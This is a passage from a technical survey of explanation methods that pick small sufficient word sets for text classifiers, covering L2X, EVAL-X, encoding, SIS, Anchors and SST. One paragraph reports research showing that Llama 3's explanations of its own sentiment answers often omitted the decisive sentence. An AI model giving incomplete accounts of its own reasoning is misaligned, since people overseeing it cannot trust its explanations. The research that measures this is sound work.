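$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim \text{coin flips}}\left[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\right].$$

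Here $m(x,r)$ is the input with the features outside $r$ masked. Since the coin flips don't depend on the label, the pattern of gaps gives no information about it, and the evaluator has to rely on the content. A perfectly trained evaluator would give the true probability of each label given any set of features.

EVAL-X identified the correct digit from L2X's single pixels 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to build a selector, REAL-X. Its predictor is trained on coin-flip masks and doesn't adapt to the selector's choices, so the selector has to find features that work for this predictor. REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, where chance is roughly 50%. Two radiologists ranked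 four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. They ranked REAL-X first almost every time, and L2X had the worst average rank.

For long texts, however, the coin flips almost never leave only a few words. If each word of a 231-word review is kept with probability 0.5, the number kept has a mean of 115.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{231\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 7.6$. Ten words is almost 14 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of keeping ten or fewer is about 3 in $10^{53}$, so the evaluator never trains on anything resembling a ten-word selection. If it does badly on L2X's ten words, the cause may be the choice of words or the evaluator's lack of training on such short inputs.

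The digits have the same problem, because a coin-flip mask leaves about 392 of the 784 pixels. The 11.4% may therefore understate what one pixel reveals, though the true figure can't be close to 96%. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate networks, one for every possible subset of features, and found only small differences. But they used artificial data with eleven features, where each of the 2,048 subsets turns up regularly. For reviews, an easy improvement would be to draw at the start how many words to keep, so that small selections are as common in training as large ones.

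*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) also shows that, on text, a simple selector that encodes the label can raise its EVAL-X scores arbitrarily.

### Why L2X's film-review result can't be a private code

The digit experiment gives little reason to doubt L2X's 90.8% on film reviews. The 96% on digits came from a predictor trained together with the selector, but the 90.8% came from the original CNN, which was trained on full reviews without the selector. If L2X had kept commas in negative reviews and full stops in positive ones, the CNN would have received ten punctuation marks with no particular bearing on its prediction. It would mostly have predicted its default label, and agreement would have been close to 50%.

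The results from human readers support this reply. The readers also knew of no convention linking the choice of words to the label, yet their judgments from the ten words L2X selected usually agreed with the CNN's label. Whatever the selector conveyed, it used words that people and the CNN understand in the same way.

Jethani and colleagues also object that heavily masked reviews are unlike the classifier's training data, but that would be true even if a person had chosen the words.

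So a private code is not the explanation. But the selector can also influence the result with words whose meaning everyone shares.

### One-sided picking

Take a review with 14 favourable and 12 unfavourable words, and a classifier that adds 1 for each favourable word, subtracts 1 for each unfavourable one and ignores the rest. The full review scores +2. The standard formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this into a probability of 0.88 for positive. Now let a selector keep ten words:

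| Words the classifier sees | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| Full review: 14 favourable, 12 unfavourable | +2 | 0.88 |
| 10 favourable | +10 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 unfavourable | −10 | below 0.0001 |
| 6 favourable, 4 unfavourable | +2 | 0.88 |

Ten words from a review can lead the classifier to predict either label, with more confidence than it has when given the full review. In every row, the classifier responds correctly to the words it receives, but the selector chose those words.

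By comparison, when a selector draws ten of the 26 opinion words at random, without using the label, favourable words are in the majority in 46% of draws, unfavourable words in 24%, and the two tie in 30%. If ties go either way equally often, the label stays the same in 61% of draws. A selector that uses the label can raise this to 100%, and the extra 39 points come entirely from its choice of words.

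If every review were mixed like this one, post-hoc accuracy would measure how well the selector can predict the classifier's label. The selector would pick words for the side it predicts, so the labels would agree exactly when that prediction was right. A score of about 90% would then be unremarkable, since a linear classifier that ignores word order gets 88.6% of the IMDB test reviews right, and a network that reads whole reviews should be able to predict the CNN's label about as well. But many IMDB reviews are not mixed, and one that is all praise doesn't give the selector ten unfavourable words to choose from.

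Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) worked out the theory behind this effect in *Don't be fooled*. They distinguish methods that score words for a particular label from methods that don't. Many popular attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, score words for a label. When used to explain the predicted label, such a method can give low scores to all the evidence against that label. They proved that the top-ranked words can then make the predicted label look more likely than the full text does.

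In their example, a hospital patient has a 55% chance of readmission according to the full discharge summary, which notes that the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out *denies*, the chance may appear to be 80%. The example assumes that the method is given the true outcome, but the mechanism is the same when it uses the predicted label. They instead recommend methods designed to keep the probabilities of all labels close to their values on the full text. In the mixed review, such a method would choose six favourable and four unfavourable words.

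How easily a film-review selector's choice of words can reveal the answer depends on the selector's design. AIM chooses words for the predicted label, so its design makes it pick one side. The selector of Liang and colleagues also receives the classifier's output. L2X doesn't, and its training objective discourages exaggeration. If its companion scored words exactly as the classifier in the example does, ten favourable words would give an average surprise of 1.19, compared with 0.37 for the six-and-four selection.

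This only weakly restrains the selector, because the companion trains together with it and can learn that ten words of praise sometimes come from a review the classifier was only 88% sure about. Training then puts much less pressure on the selector to include the complaints.

### A definition of encoding, and what it catches

Private codes and one-sided picking have something in common. In both, the fact that the selector chose certain words says more about the label than the words do. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this into a definition. Let $x_v=a$ mean that the text has the words $a$ at the positions $v$, and let $E_v=1$ mean that the selector chose exactly those positions. A selector *encodes* if, for some selections that actually occur,

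$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\ E_v=1)\ \neq\ P(y\mid x_v=a).$$

Suppose 100 reviews all contain both *moving* and *dull*, and 60 of them are positive. A review that contains *moving* is therefore 60% likely to be positive. If a selector keeps *moving* in the positive reviews and *dull* in the negative ones, a review where it kept *moving* is 100% likely to be positive. Because these probabilities differ, the selector encodes, even though *moving* is a sensible word to keep.

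One example from Puli and colleagues is especially close to the L2X case. Some reviews describe a terrible day and then a film that was "not great". A selector identifies the review as negative from "not great" but keeps *terrible*, because that word is usually a clearer sign of a negative review. The resulting label is correct, and the original classifier would probably give the same one, so post-hoc accuracy wouldn't reveal that *terrible* describes the day and not the film.

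Puli and colleagues also used the definition to prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when the selector can keep only a few features, that score can be unattainable, and a selector that encodes may then score higher than one that doesn't.

A version of their example uses three coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ shows heads, the label copies $a$ nine times out of ten. If $c$ shows tails, it copies $b$ nine times out of ten. The selector may keep only one coin, so it looks at $c$ and keeps $a$ on heads or $b$ on tails. If the choice of coin revealed nothing, the kept coin would match the label 70% of the time, but it matches 90% of the time because the choice reveals $c$. EVAL-X ignores what the choice reveals and still gives this selector a score of −0.44 (higher is better), compared with −0.69 for a selector that always keeps $c$, whose choice reveals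 nothing.

In the 2021 experiments, REAL-X had a penalty for each feature it kept but no fixed limit, and it always kept the feature that served as $c$. L2X kept that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the data set. But when Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it dropped $c$ and encoded its value in at least 80% of cases in a simulation, and in every case on a set of composite images. A limit of ten words out of 231 puts similar pressure on a selector.

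Their own score, STRIPE-X, starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of words gives about the label beyond what the words themselves give. With a large enough penalty, every selector that encodes scores below every selector that doesn't. In practice, trained networks have to estimate that information, and errors in the estimate can lower the score of a harmless selector or leave an encoding selector with too small a penalty.

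Language models that explain their own answers can encode too. Puli and colleagues wrote short reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model, for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it gave the correct adjective but left out the second sentence, which determines what the adjective refers to. A reader who saw only *hollow* or *resplendent* would not know that the second sentence mattered. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the limit for selections that don't encode.

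### Reversing the label as a control

A more direct control for the ten-word result than any of these scores is to run the selector for both labels. For each review, the selector picks ten words that support the predicted label and ten that support the opposite label, and the original classifier is run on each set. If only the first set makes the classifier predict the label it was picked to support, the review favors the predicted label, and ten words are enough to show it. If both sets do, the selector's choice determined the outcome.

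Vo and colleagues in effect ran this control on the GRU when they had AIM select words for each label in turn. Both sets of words succeeded on nearly all reviews, so we can learn almost nothing from AIM's high agreement with the GRU about whether a review is positive or negative.

For the control on L2X, the selector has to train against a fixed network, such as the original classifier. Swapping the two labels in the training data and training again isn't enough, because the companion network would learn to swap its outputs and the selector would go on choosing the same words.

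Another control would score every word in the vocabulary once, independently of any review, by how strongly it moves the classifier in *either* direction, and then keep the ten strongest words in each review. Like the selectors of Parvez and colleagues, this one cannot favour the predicted label. It would do as well as L2X on a review full of praise, but no better than the random draw on the mixed review. The difference in post-hoc accuracy between this selector and L2X would show how much L2X gains from using the rest of the review.

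Looking separately at reviews about which the classifier was unsure would also help. One-sided picking should make it more confident about these reviews when given ten words than when given the full text, as in the example, where its confidence rose from 0.88 to more than 0.9999. On average, L2X's ten words made the GRU considerably less confident, which is mild evidence against heavy exaggeration by L2X. But most IMDB reviews are clear-cut, so the average could easily hide the opposite pattern in the mixed ones. Chen and colleagues published neither a reversed-label test nor a breakdown by confidence for their CNN, so it is unknown how much of the 90.8% comes from the selector's choice of side.

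## How small can a sufficient set be, and how is it found?

L2X keeps ten words from every review, so its scores can't show whether three would have been enough. Answering that requires searching each document separately for its minimum sufficient set, which no known method does reliably for neural networks. Current methods find sets that are small but not necessarily minimal, with reported sizes ranging from about 1% of a review to about half of it.

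### Why nobody can check every set

Proving that a set of ten sufficient words in a 231-word review is the smallest possible means ruling out every set of nine words or fewer. There are about $4.6\times10^{15}$ of these, and checking them at a million runs of the classifier per second would take almost 150 years. Checking all of the about $10^{17}$ sets of ten words would take about 3,100 years. Under baseline masking, checking only the nine-word sets isn't enough, because a set of three words may be sufficient even if every set of nine fails.

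A cleverer search might skip most of these sets. But Bassan and colleagues proved that no search can be fast for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The question is whether a document has a sufficient set of at most $k$ words, and its difficulty depends on the kind of sufficiency:

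| Sufficiency | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP contains the questions for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Here one run of the classifier checks a set. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. |
| Probabilistic | NP$^{PP}$-hard | Checking a solution involves counting: what share of all possible replacements keeps the label? "Hard" means at least as difficult as everything in the class. |
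| Robust | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Checking a solution means ruling out every counterexample, here every permitted replacement that might change the label. |

The baseline result has a short proof. Given a logic puzzle with $n$ on/off switches, we can build a network that outputs "positive" if the switches solve the puzzle or are all on. Each of the document's $n$ words controls one switch, which is on if the word is kept and off if it is masked. If "all on" doesn't solve the puzzle, which is easy to test, then fewer than $n$ words are sufficient exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a fast way to decide that for every puzzle.

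Even finding a set close to the smallest size is hard. For any $\epsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the minimum size, and $\Sigma_2^P$-hard to guarantee a robust set within a factor of $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$. With $n=231$ words and $\epsilon=0.1$, the first factor is about 134, so a method could return 134 words when one is enough and still meet the guarantee.

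The published proof of the baseline bound has a gap because it starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, which is the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. The sufficient set corresponds to the points outside the clique, and a simple method gets within a factor of two of the smallest such remainder. The bound still holds, because one can add many dummy switches to the logic puzzle that matter only for the "all on" rule. The few original switches are then enough if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise the smallest sufficient set is the whole document. Any method that could tell these two cases apart would solve the puzzle.

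These are worst-case results about networks that encode logic puzzles, and a trained sentiment classifier may be much easier to search. The theorems rule out a fast method whose answers are guaranteed to be close to the minimum for every network.

### Removing words one at a time

Carter and colleagues use the name *sufficient input subsets* (SIS) both for their method and for the sets it returns. It applies to any document on which the model's output reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$, and it works in three steps:

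1. **Backward selection.** Mask each remaining word in turn and run the model. Permanently mask the word whose absence leaves the output highest. Repeat until no words are left.
2. **Rebuilding.** Starting from the blank text, put the words back in reverse order until the output reaches $\tau$. The restored words are a sufficient set.
3. **Repeating.** Mask that set for good. If the rest of the document still reaches $\tau$, go back to step 1 with the words that remain.

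Take the six-word review "Gripping, not bad, slightly weak ending". A classifier gives *gripping* +4, *slightly* +1, *ending* 0, *not* −1, *bad* −2 and *weak* −2. It adds a bonus of 8 when *not* and *bad* are both visible, which makes the pair worth +5. Masked words count as zero, and the label is positive if the score is at least 2. The full review scores 8. The table shows the score after masking each word that is still in play:

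| Round | gripping | not | bad | slightly | weak | ending | Permanently masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 | weak |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 | – | 10 | ending |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 | – | – | slightly |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | gripping |
| 5 | – | −2 | −1 | – | – | – | bad |
| 6 | – | 0 | – | – | – | – | not |

Rebuilding starts with *not*, which scores −1. Adding *bad* brings the score to 5, so the first sufficient set is {not, bad}. The other four words still score 3 together, so the search runs again on them and returns {gripping}. The remaining three words score −1, so the search stops.

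The first pass took 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 runs of the classifier. Rebuilding needed no new runs, since backward selection had already scored those texts. For $p$ words the first pass takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs, which is 26,796 for a 231-word review. If it finds nine words, the second pass takes another 24,753. That is a lot for one review but far fewer than $10^{17}$, and because the runs within a round are independent, a graphics processor can do them together.

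Stopping as soon as the output drops below the threshold would take less computation, but the output can recover. Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten 9. As pixels are removed, the classifier's confidence dips below the threshold of 0.7 and later climbs back to 0.704 with far fewer pixels left, so stopping at the dip would have returned a much larger set.

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the sets the procedure returns. The first states that dropping any single word from a set takes the classifier's output below $\tau$, and that the set is the smallest sufficient one among those the backward pass went through. The first claim holds because backward selection always masks the word whose removal leaves the output highest. If removing that word takes the output below the threshold, removing any other word in the set would too.

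However, the pass checks very few sets. In the example it returned {not, bad} first, although {gripping} is smaller, because in round 4 the pair was worth more than *gripping*. So the first set is minimal but not minimum. A local search, which swaps words in and out of a set, can sometimes undo such an early choice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set either.

The second proposition is that masking all the returned sets together takes the output below $\tau$, unless they cover the whole document. Carter and colleagues also describe the collection as complete, meaning that no sufficient set lies outside it, but this doesn't follow. Suppose *weak* had a weight of −4 instead of −2. The first pass would again return {not, bad}, but the other four words would now score only 1, so the search would stop. *Gripping* would still score 4 by itself, but SIS would never return it. The number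 of sets SIS returns can therefore be too low for documents that contain evidence on both sides.

### What SIS found in beer reviews

Carter and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict beer reviewers' ratings of aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. They searched for sets of words that kept a strongly positive output at 0.85 or above, or a strongly negative one at 0.45 or below. Masking a random word with the average embedding barely changed the aroma output. The standard deviation of the change was 0.013, compared with 0.018 when they swapped in another random word.

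The paper compared sufficient input subsets (SIS) with three ways of ranking words. The first masks each word by itself and records the drop in the model's output. The second is LIME, and the third is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral text to the real one. To compare the methods at equal sufficiency, the paper took words from the top of each ranking until the output reached the threshold. The table gives the median share of the text that each method needed, with the largest share in brackets.

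| Rating | SIS | Masking one word at a time | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 3.9% (17.3%) | 5.1% (18.3%) | 7.2% (84.0%) | 7.7% (89.7%) |
| Appearance | 2.6% (10.6%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.7% (89.3%) |
| Palate | 2.4% (13.7%) | 2.8% (11.8%) | 3.0% (57.0%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

Lei and colleagues reported that reviews in this collection average 145 words. In a review of that length, the SIS medians come to about six words for aroma, four for appearance and three or four for palate. The other methods' medians aren't much larger, but LIME and integrated gradients sometimes needed most of the review to reach the threshold. When Carter and colleagues kept only as many of each method's top-ranked words as SIS had used, the model's output often fell well short of the threshold.

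SIS also may not always find the smallest sufficient set. In the palate row, its largest set covered 13.7% of a review, while masking one word at a time never needed more than 11.8%. If both figures come from the same reviews, the simpler method found a smaller set at least once.

For aroma, masking a single word from a SIS set lowered the output by a median of 0.011. The median was 0.021 for words chosen by masking one at a time, which is expected because that method picks the words with the largest individual effects. Yet it needed more words than SIS did. The words with the largest individual effects don't necessarily make the smallest set, perhaps because some of them carry the same evidence, or because a word like *not* has little effect without the word it negates.

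Words outside the sufficient sets had a median effect of 0.000015. Backward selection generally began by removing words that counted against the decision. It could then remove most of the rest without changing the strong rating, but the output fell quickly as it removed the last few. Most aroma reviews had one or two separate sufficient sets, and one long review of a barleywine had three.

Some sets were single words. For a poor palate, *watery* was a complete set 302 times, *thin* 238 times and *flat* 118 times. Sets for a good aroma more often combined several words, such as *grapefruit*, *mango* and *pineapple*, or *creme* and *brulee*.

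Carter and colleagues' CNN predicted the aroma ratings about as well as their LSTM. On the test reviews, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ratings, compared with 0.76 for the LSTM. But when they grouped similar sufficient sets from the two models, the CNN's sets were often general praise. *Delicious* (56 times) and *very nice* (23 times) came only from the CNN, while 70% of the sets in a group around *complex aroma* came from the LSTM. They conclude that the CNN is worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from praise for the taste or the look.

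The groups that come entirely from the CNN support this, but the mixed ones are harder to interpret. In 12 of the 13 groups for positive ratings, most sets come from the CNN, so it probably contributed more sets overall. A group with one LSTM set in three might therefore just reflect the overall mix.

One model's sets usually failed on the other, but mismatched embeddings can't explain this because each model used its own embeddings. A set fails when the other model's output is below 0.85, so a failed set could still produce a good rating, such as 0.80.

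To compare the LSTM with human readers, Carter and colleagues used reviews in which someone had marked the sentences about aroma. They ran the LSTM on those sentences alone and measured the change in its output. In one review the output stayed at 0.90. In another it fell from 0.93 to 0.62, even though the marked sentence praised the beer's "perfectly balanced blend" of flavours. Across strongly positive reviews, this change correlated (0.49) with how much the SIS words lay inside the marked sentences, so the LSTM's sufficient words tended to be in those sentences when the sentences were enough for its prediction.

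Some of that correlation is almost guaranteed, because marked sentences that contain a whole SIS set will reach the threshold unless their other words lower the output. The correlation is therefore better evidence that SIS behaves consistently than that the LSTM reads like a person. The many reviews in which the marked sentences failed to reach the threshold are evidence that it doesn't.

### Adding words until the label holds

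*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts with an empty set and adds words to it. An anchor is a set of words such that the classifier keeps its label on at least 95% of random variations of the text that contain those words. This is probabilistic sufficiency with a failure rate of at most 5%. In the paper's example, an LSTM labels "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor is {not, bad}.

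In each round, the search extends each candidate set by one word and estimates how often the new sets keep the label. It draws more samples for the candidates whose ranking is still in doubt, then keeps the ten best. Among the sets that pass, it prefers the one that applies to the largest share of variations, which is usually a short one. Each explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues published took from a few seconds to a few minutes to generate.

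The result depends heavily on how the variations are made. The original paper replaces missing words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the released software and found that, by default, each word outside the candidate set instead has a 50% chance of being replaced with a meaningless placeholder. About half of those words therefore stay visible, whereas SIS hides all of them.

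In the six-word review, *gripping* is then no longer enough. It keeps the positive label in 13 of the 16 equally likely combinations of the words that matter, or 81%, and fails in the others because *bad* or *weak* is visible without enough praise to offset it. The pair {*not*, *bad*} keeps the label every time. A search that kept only the best candidate would begin with *gripping* and end with three words. A search that keeps ten candidates still has the word *not* in the second round and can find the pair.

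For a long, clear review, leaving half of the text visible has the opposite effect. Suppose a review has 20 favourable words and 4 unfavourable ones, each worth one point, and the label is positive above zero. Half-masked versions of this review stay positive 99.9% of the time even with no anchor, so any single word, including *the*, passes the 95% test.

Lopardo and colleagues found a similar effect in the software's output. When the classifier is very confident, many sets pass, and the software picks among them almost at random. They worked out which words the search should select and compared them with the words it did select, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. For a linear classifier on IMDB reviews, this overlap averaged 0.32 overall, but 0.59 when the classifier's confidence was below 75%. For a ten-layer network, the corresponding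 figures were 0.55 and 0.81. So a very short anchor for a confident prediction is poor evidence that those particular words mattered.

Repetition also shortens anchors. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both *very* and *good*. If *very* occurs four times, all four copies disappear in one of 16 variations, or 6.25%, which is over the 5% limit, so the anchor must include *very*. With a fifth copy, the chance drops to about 3% and the anchor shrinks to {good}, even though the classifier still requires both words.

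Predictions that the classifier is unsure about need long anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a table of personal data, in which a model assigns a 57% chance that someone earns more than $50,000. The anchor contains nine of the person's twelve attributes because almost any change would reverse the prediction.

### A classifier that outputs its own sufficient set

SIS and Anchors both run the classifier many times for every document. Bassan and colleagues avoid this with *sufficient subset training* (SST), which trains a classifier to output a sufficient set along with its label. The network gives each token a number between 0 and 1, and the tokens that get at least 0.5 form the set $S$. During training, the same network then reads the text a second time with everything outside $S$ masked. Training lowers the sum

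$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}} .$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the network when the masked text gets a different label from the full text. The third adds up the numbers given to the tokens, so $\xi$ controls how heavily a large set is penalised.

They tested SST on IMDB reviews with BERT, a transformer network pretrained on a large amount of other text. One version masked tokens with BERT's mask token, and the other replaced them with random tokens. For comparison, they applied SIS and Anchors to an ordinary BERT classifier. The last two columns show how often the selected tokens kept the label under each kind of masking.

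| Method | Average size | Average time | Timed out after 10 minutes | Label kept, mask token | Label kept, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 22.4 s | 20.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| Anchors, similar words as replacements | 1.2% | 19.7 s | 12.3% | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 14.9 s | 0% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| SST, trained with the mask token | 29.0% | about 0.001 s | 0% | 98.1% | 75.7% |
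| SST, trained with random tokens | 49.7% | about 0.001 s | 0% | 77.7% | 95.7% |

In a 231-token text, these sizes are about 3 tokens for Anchors, 52 for SIS, and 67 and 115 for the two versions of SST.

SST is thousands of times faster once the classifier is trained. Training took about two to four times as long as usual, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. But SST can't explain a classifier that already exists, and its sets aren't especially small. When the tokens outside the set were replaced with the mask token, SIS kept the label almost exactly as often with fewer tokens. SST's larger sets are much more faithful than those from Anchors, as Bassan and colleagues claim, but they are much more faithful than those from SIS only when the other tokens are replaced with random ones.

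SST could learn a private code too, because the same network selects the tokens and then reads them, and it trains on its own selections. The version trained with the mask token kept the label in 98.1% of cases, but in only 75.7% when random tokens filled the gaps. A code that relied on the pattern of gaps would cause such a drop, but so would unfamiliarity with random tokens.

### Why the sizes differ so much

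The 1% that Anchors reports and the 23% that SIS reports measure different things. Anchors requires its few words to keep the label while much of the review is still visible. When everything else was hidden, those words kept the label in only 39.6% of cases, or 23.4% for the version with similar words. Both rates are below the roughly 50% that a blank text should reach on balanced reviews. Time-outs may explain part of the shortfall if they counted as failures, but not all of it.

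Random tokens are a harder test than a mask token because some of them are evidence for the other label, and the selected words have to outweigh them. Bassan and colleagues say this is probably why SST kept more of the text when it trained with random tokens. In one negative review, words such as "don't" and "off" were enough with the mask token, but with random tokens the network kept longer phrases such as "really hard" and "off the tv".

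The 49.7% doesn't necessarily show that BERT needs half of a review, because the sets may have stayed near their starting size. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the sets stay at 50% of the input when the penalty $\xi$ on set size is close to zero. The numbers start out random, so about half of them are above 0.5, and nothing pushes them down. On IMDB, the penalty for the version with random tokens was ten times lower than for the version with the mask token, and it may have been too low to shrink the sets.

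The size of a sufficient set depends on how much of the original the replacements can destroy, so stricter-sounding kinds of sufficiency do not always require larger sets. On the digits, SST kept 23.7% of the pixels when it replaced the rest with black, 1.4% under a robust test and 0.65% with random replacements. The robust and random tests allowed only limited changes to each pixel, so the hidden part of the image still resembled the original.

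The size of a sufficient set also depends on the task. Bassan and colleagues also trained SST on pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With the mask token, the sets averaged 39% of the text, compared with 29% on IMDB. A single *awful* can settle the sentiment of a review, but a contradiction between two sentences involves words from both.

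The remaining gap is between SIS on beer reviews, with medians of 2.4% to 3.9%, and SIS on IMDB, with a mean of 22.6%. Both tests replace all the other words with a fixed stand-in, but the stand-ins differ, and medians aren't directly comparable with a mean. The tasks differ too, since the beer models predicted ratings for one aspect of a drink, while BERT classified opinions of whole films. Because the networks also differ, the higher figure can't be attributed to BERT until someone runs SIS on an LSTM and a transformer with the same reviews and the same threshold.

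## Why do CNN and LSTM classifiers need so few words?

CNNs and LSTMs classify a review in different ways, but in both, most words have little or no influence on the label. A CNN keeps only the strongest response of each filter. An LSTM keeps something like a running total, and a few words add far more to it than the rest.

### What max-pooling keeps

A *filter* is one of the CNN's pattern detectors. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write its work in two steps. Join the embeddings of the words in window $i$ into one long list $\mathbf{u}_i$, and let $\mathbf{f}_j$ be the weights of filter $j$. Then

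$$F_{ij}=\langle \mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{f}_j\rangle,\qquad p_j=\max\bigl(0,\ \max_i F_{ij}\bigr).$$

The first formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get the filter's response to that window. The second formula is max-pooling, which gives zero if every response is negative. The last layers receive only the numbers $p_j$, one per filter.

This example applies three filters, each three words wide, to the ten-word text "good cast slow plot but the ending is truly wonderful". Filter A responds to praise and adds 4 for *wonderful* and 2 for *good*. Filter B responds to emphatic praise and adds 2 for *truly* in the middle of the window and 1 for *wonderful*. Filter C responds to complaints about pace and adds 1 for *plot* in the middle of the window and 2 for *slow*. All other words add zero.

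| Window | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| good cast slow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cast slow plot | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| slow plot but | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the next four windows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| is truly wonderful | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Kept by max-pooling** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

The score is A + B − C, and a score above zero counts as positive. The full text scores 4. Masking *good*, *cast*, *but*, *the*, *ending* and *is* all at once leaves the score at 4. Five of these words have zero weight in every filter. *Good* has a weight of 2 in filter A, but *wonderful* has a higher weight there, so the last layer never receives the 2 points from *good*.

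*Wonderful* alone is enough to keep the label, though not the exact score. It scores 5 by itself, more than the full text, because the complaint no longer lowers the score. If we mask only *wonderful*, filter A picks up *good* instead and the score is 1, still positive. A word with no effect on the full text's score can therefore become important once a stronger word is masked.

A model with 250 filters, like the one Chen and colleagues used, passes on at most 250 windows. This limit hardly matters for a 231-word review, which has only 229 three-word windows. If each filter selected its window at random, the 250 filters would select about 152 different windows, covering 96% of the words. Max-pooling can explain a ten-word result only if many filters select the same windows, or if many of the values they pass on don't affect the label.

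### How many of the kept windows matter

Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest score, even when nothing in the text matches the pattern the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues call the window with that score *deliberate* if the filter responded strongly to it, and *accidental* if its score was low but every other window scored even lower.

To separate the two, they first assigned each filter to the label that its value raises most in the final layer. A threshold's *purity* is the share of filter values above it for which the filter's label matches the network's prediction. For each filter, they chose the lowest threshold that gave a purity of 0.75. They then set every value below its filter's threshold to zero and measured accuracy again.

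On short film reviews, applying the threshold removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Jacovi and colleagues saw similar results on electronics reviews. One filter was so uninformative that the threshold removed 99.99% of its values.

So nearly half of the values that max-pooling passes on can be removed. If the same share could be removed with 250 filters, 140 values would remain, which is still far more than ten words. The networks in this experiment had at most 50 filters per layer, and the texts were single sentences or snippets, so the share may well differ for full-length reviews.

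The rest of the reduction has to come from overlap among the selected windows and from unequal filter values. Jacovi and colleagues showed both when they ran a network with only ten filters on a 15-token review praising a product that "fits perfectly". The ten filters picked eight different windows. Three filters for the positive label had values of 5.8, 4.6 and 4.1, all from windows around *fits perfectly* and *very well*. The six filters for the negative label had values no higher than 2.1, since the review contained no complaint. None of the selected windows included the word *nice*.

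*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) disputes that high values mark the important windows. When pooling kept each filter's second-highest, third-highest or a lower value instead of the maximum, performance went up and down with no clear pattern. But a strong word sits in three overlapping windows, so the second-highest value often comes from the same word as the highest. The networks were probably also trained with the changed pooling, so they could have adapted to it. The result suggests that a CNN can learn from values other than the maximum. It is weaker evidence against the thresholds, because Jacovi and colleagues tested those on networks already trained with ordinary max-pooling.

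### Sufficient sets of phrases

In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) searched for sufficient sets among the phrases that a CNN's filters select. Their film-review model took texts of up to 50 words and had 120 filters, 40 each for single words, pairs and triples. For each selected phrase, they added up the contributions of all the filters that selected it. They then switched off the phrases that supported the prediction, weakest first, until the label changed.

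This is a stricter test than the one Carter and colleagues used, because it keeps the phrases that count against the prediction. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze argue that praise would naturally be enough for a positive label if all the complaints were removed, so the sufficient phrases should have to outweigh the complaints.

Their sets are still short. In a sentence about a film, the phrases *best*, *best scene* and *best scene in* were enough, and because they overlap, they contain only three different words. For the question "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", the phrase *how far is* was enough for a model that predicts answer types to predict a number. But these are single examples, and the paper gives no average size over a test set.

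The paper also calls a phrase *necessary* if switching off its filters changes the label. In the ten-word example, *is truly wonderful* is necessary because switching off filters A and B leaves a score of −3. Masking those three words in the text gives −1 instead, because filter A still responds to *good*. If the text contained a stronger word than *good*, masking the phrase would not change the label, but switching off its filters still would. A necessary phrase in this sense is one that the network used, even if the text contains a substitute for it.

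### A running total in recurrent networks

Every word can change an LSTM's memory, since no step discards all but the strongest window. If the gate $f_t$ stays close to 1, the memory keeps its old content and adds each word's contribution, as a running total does.

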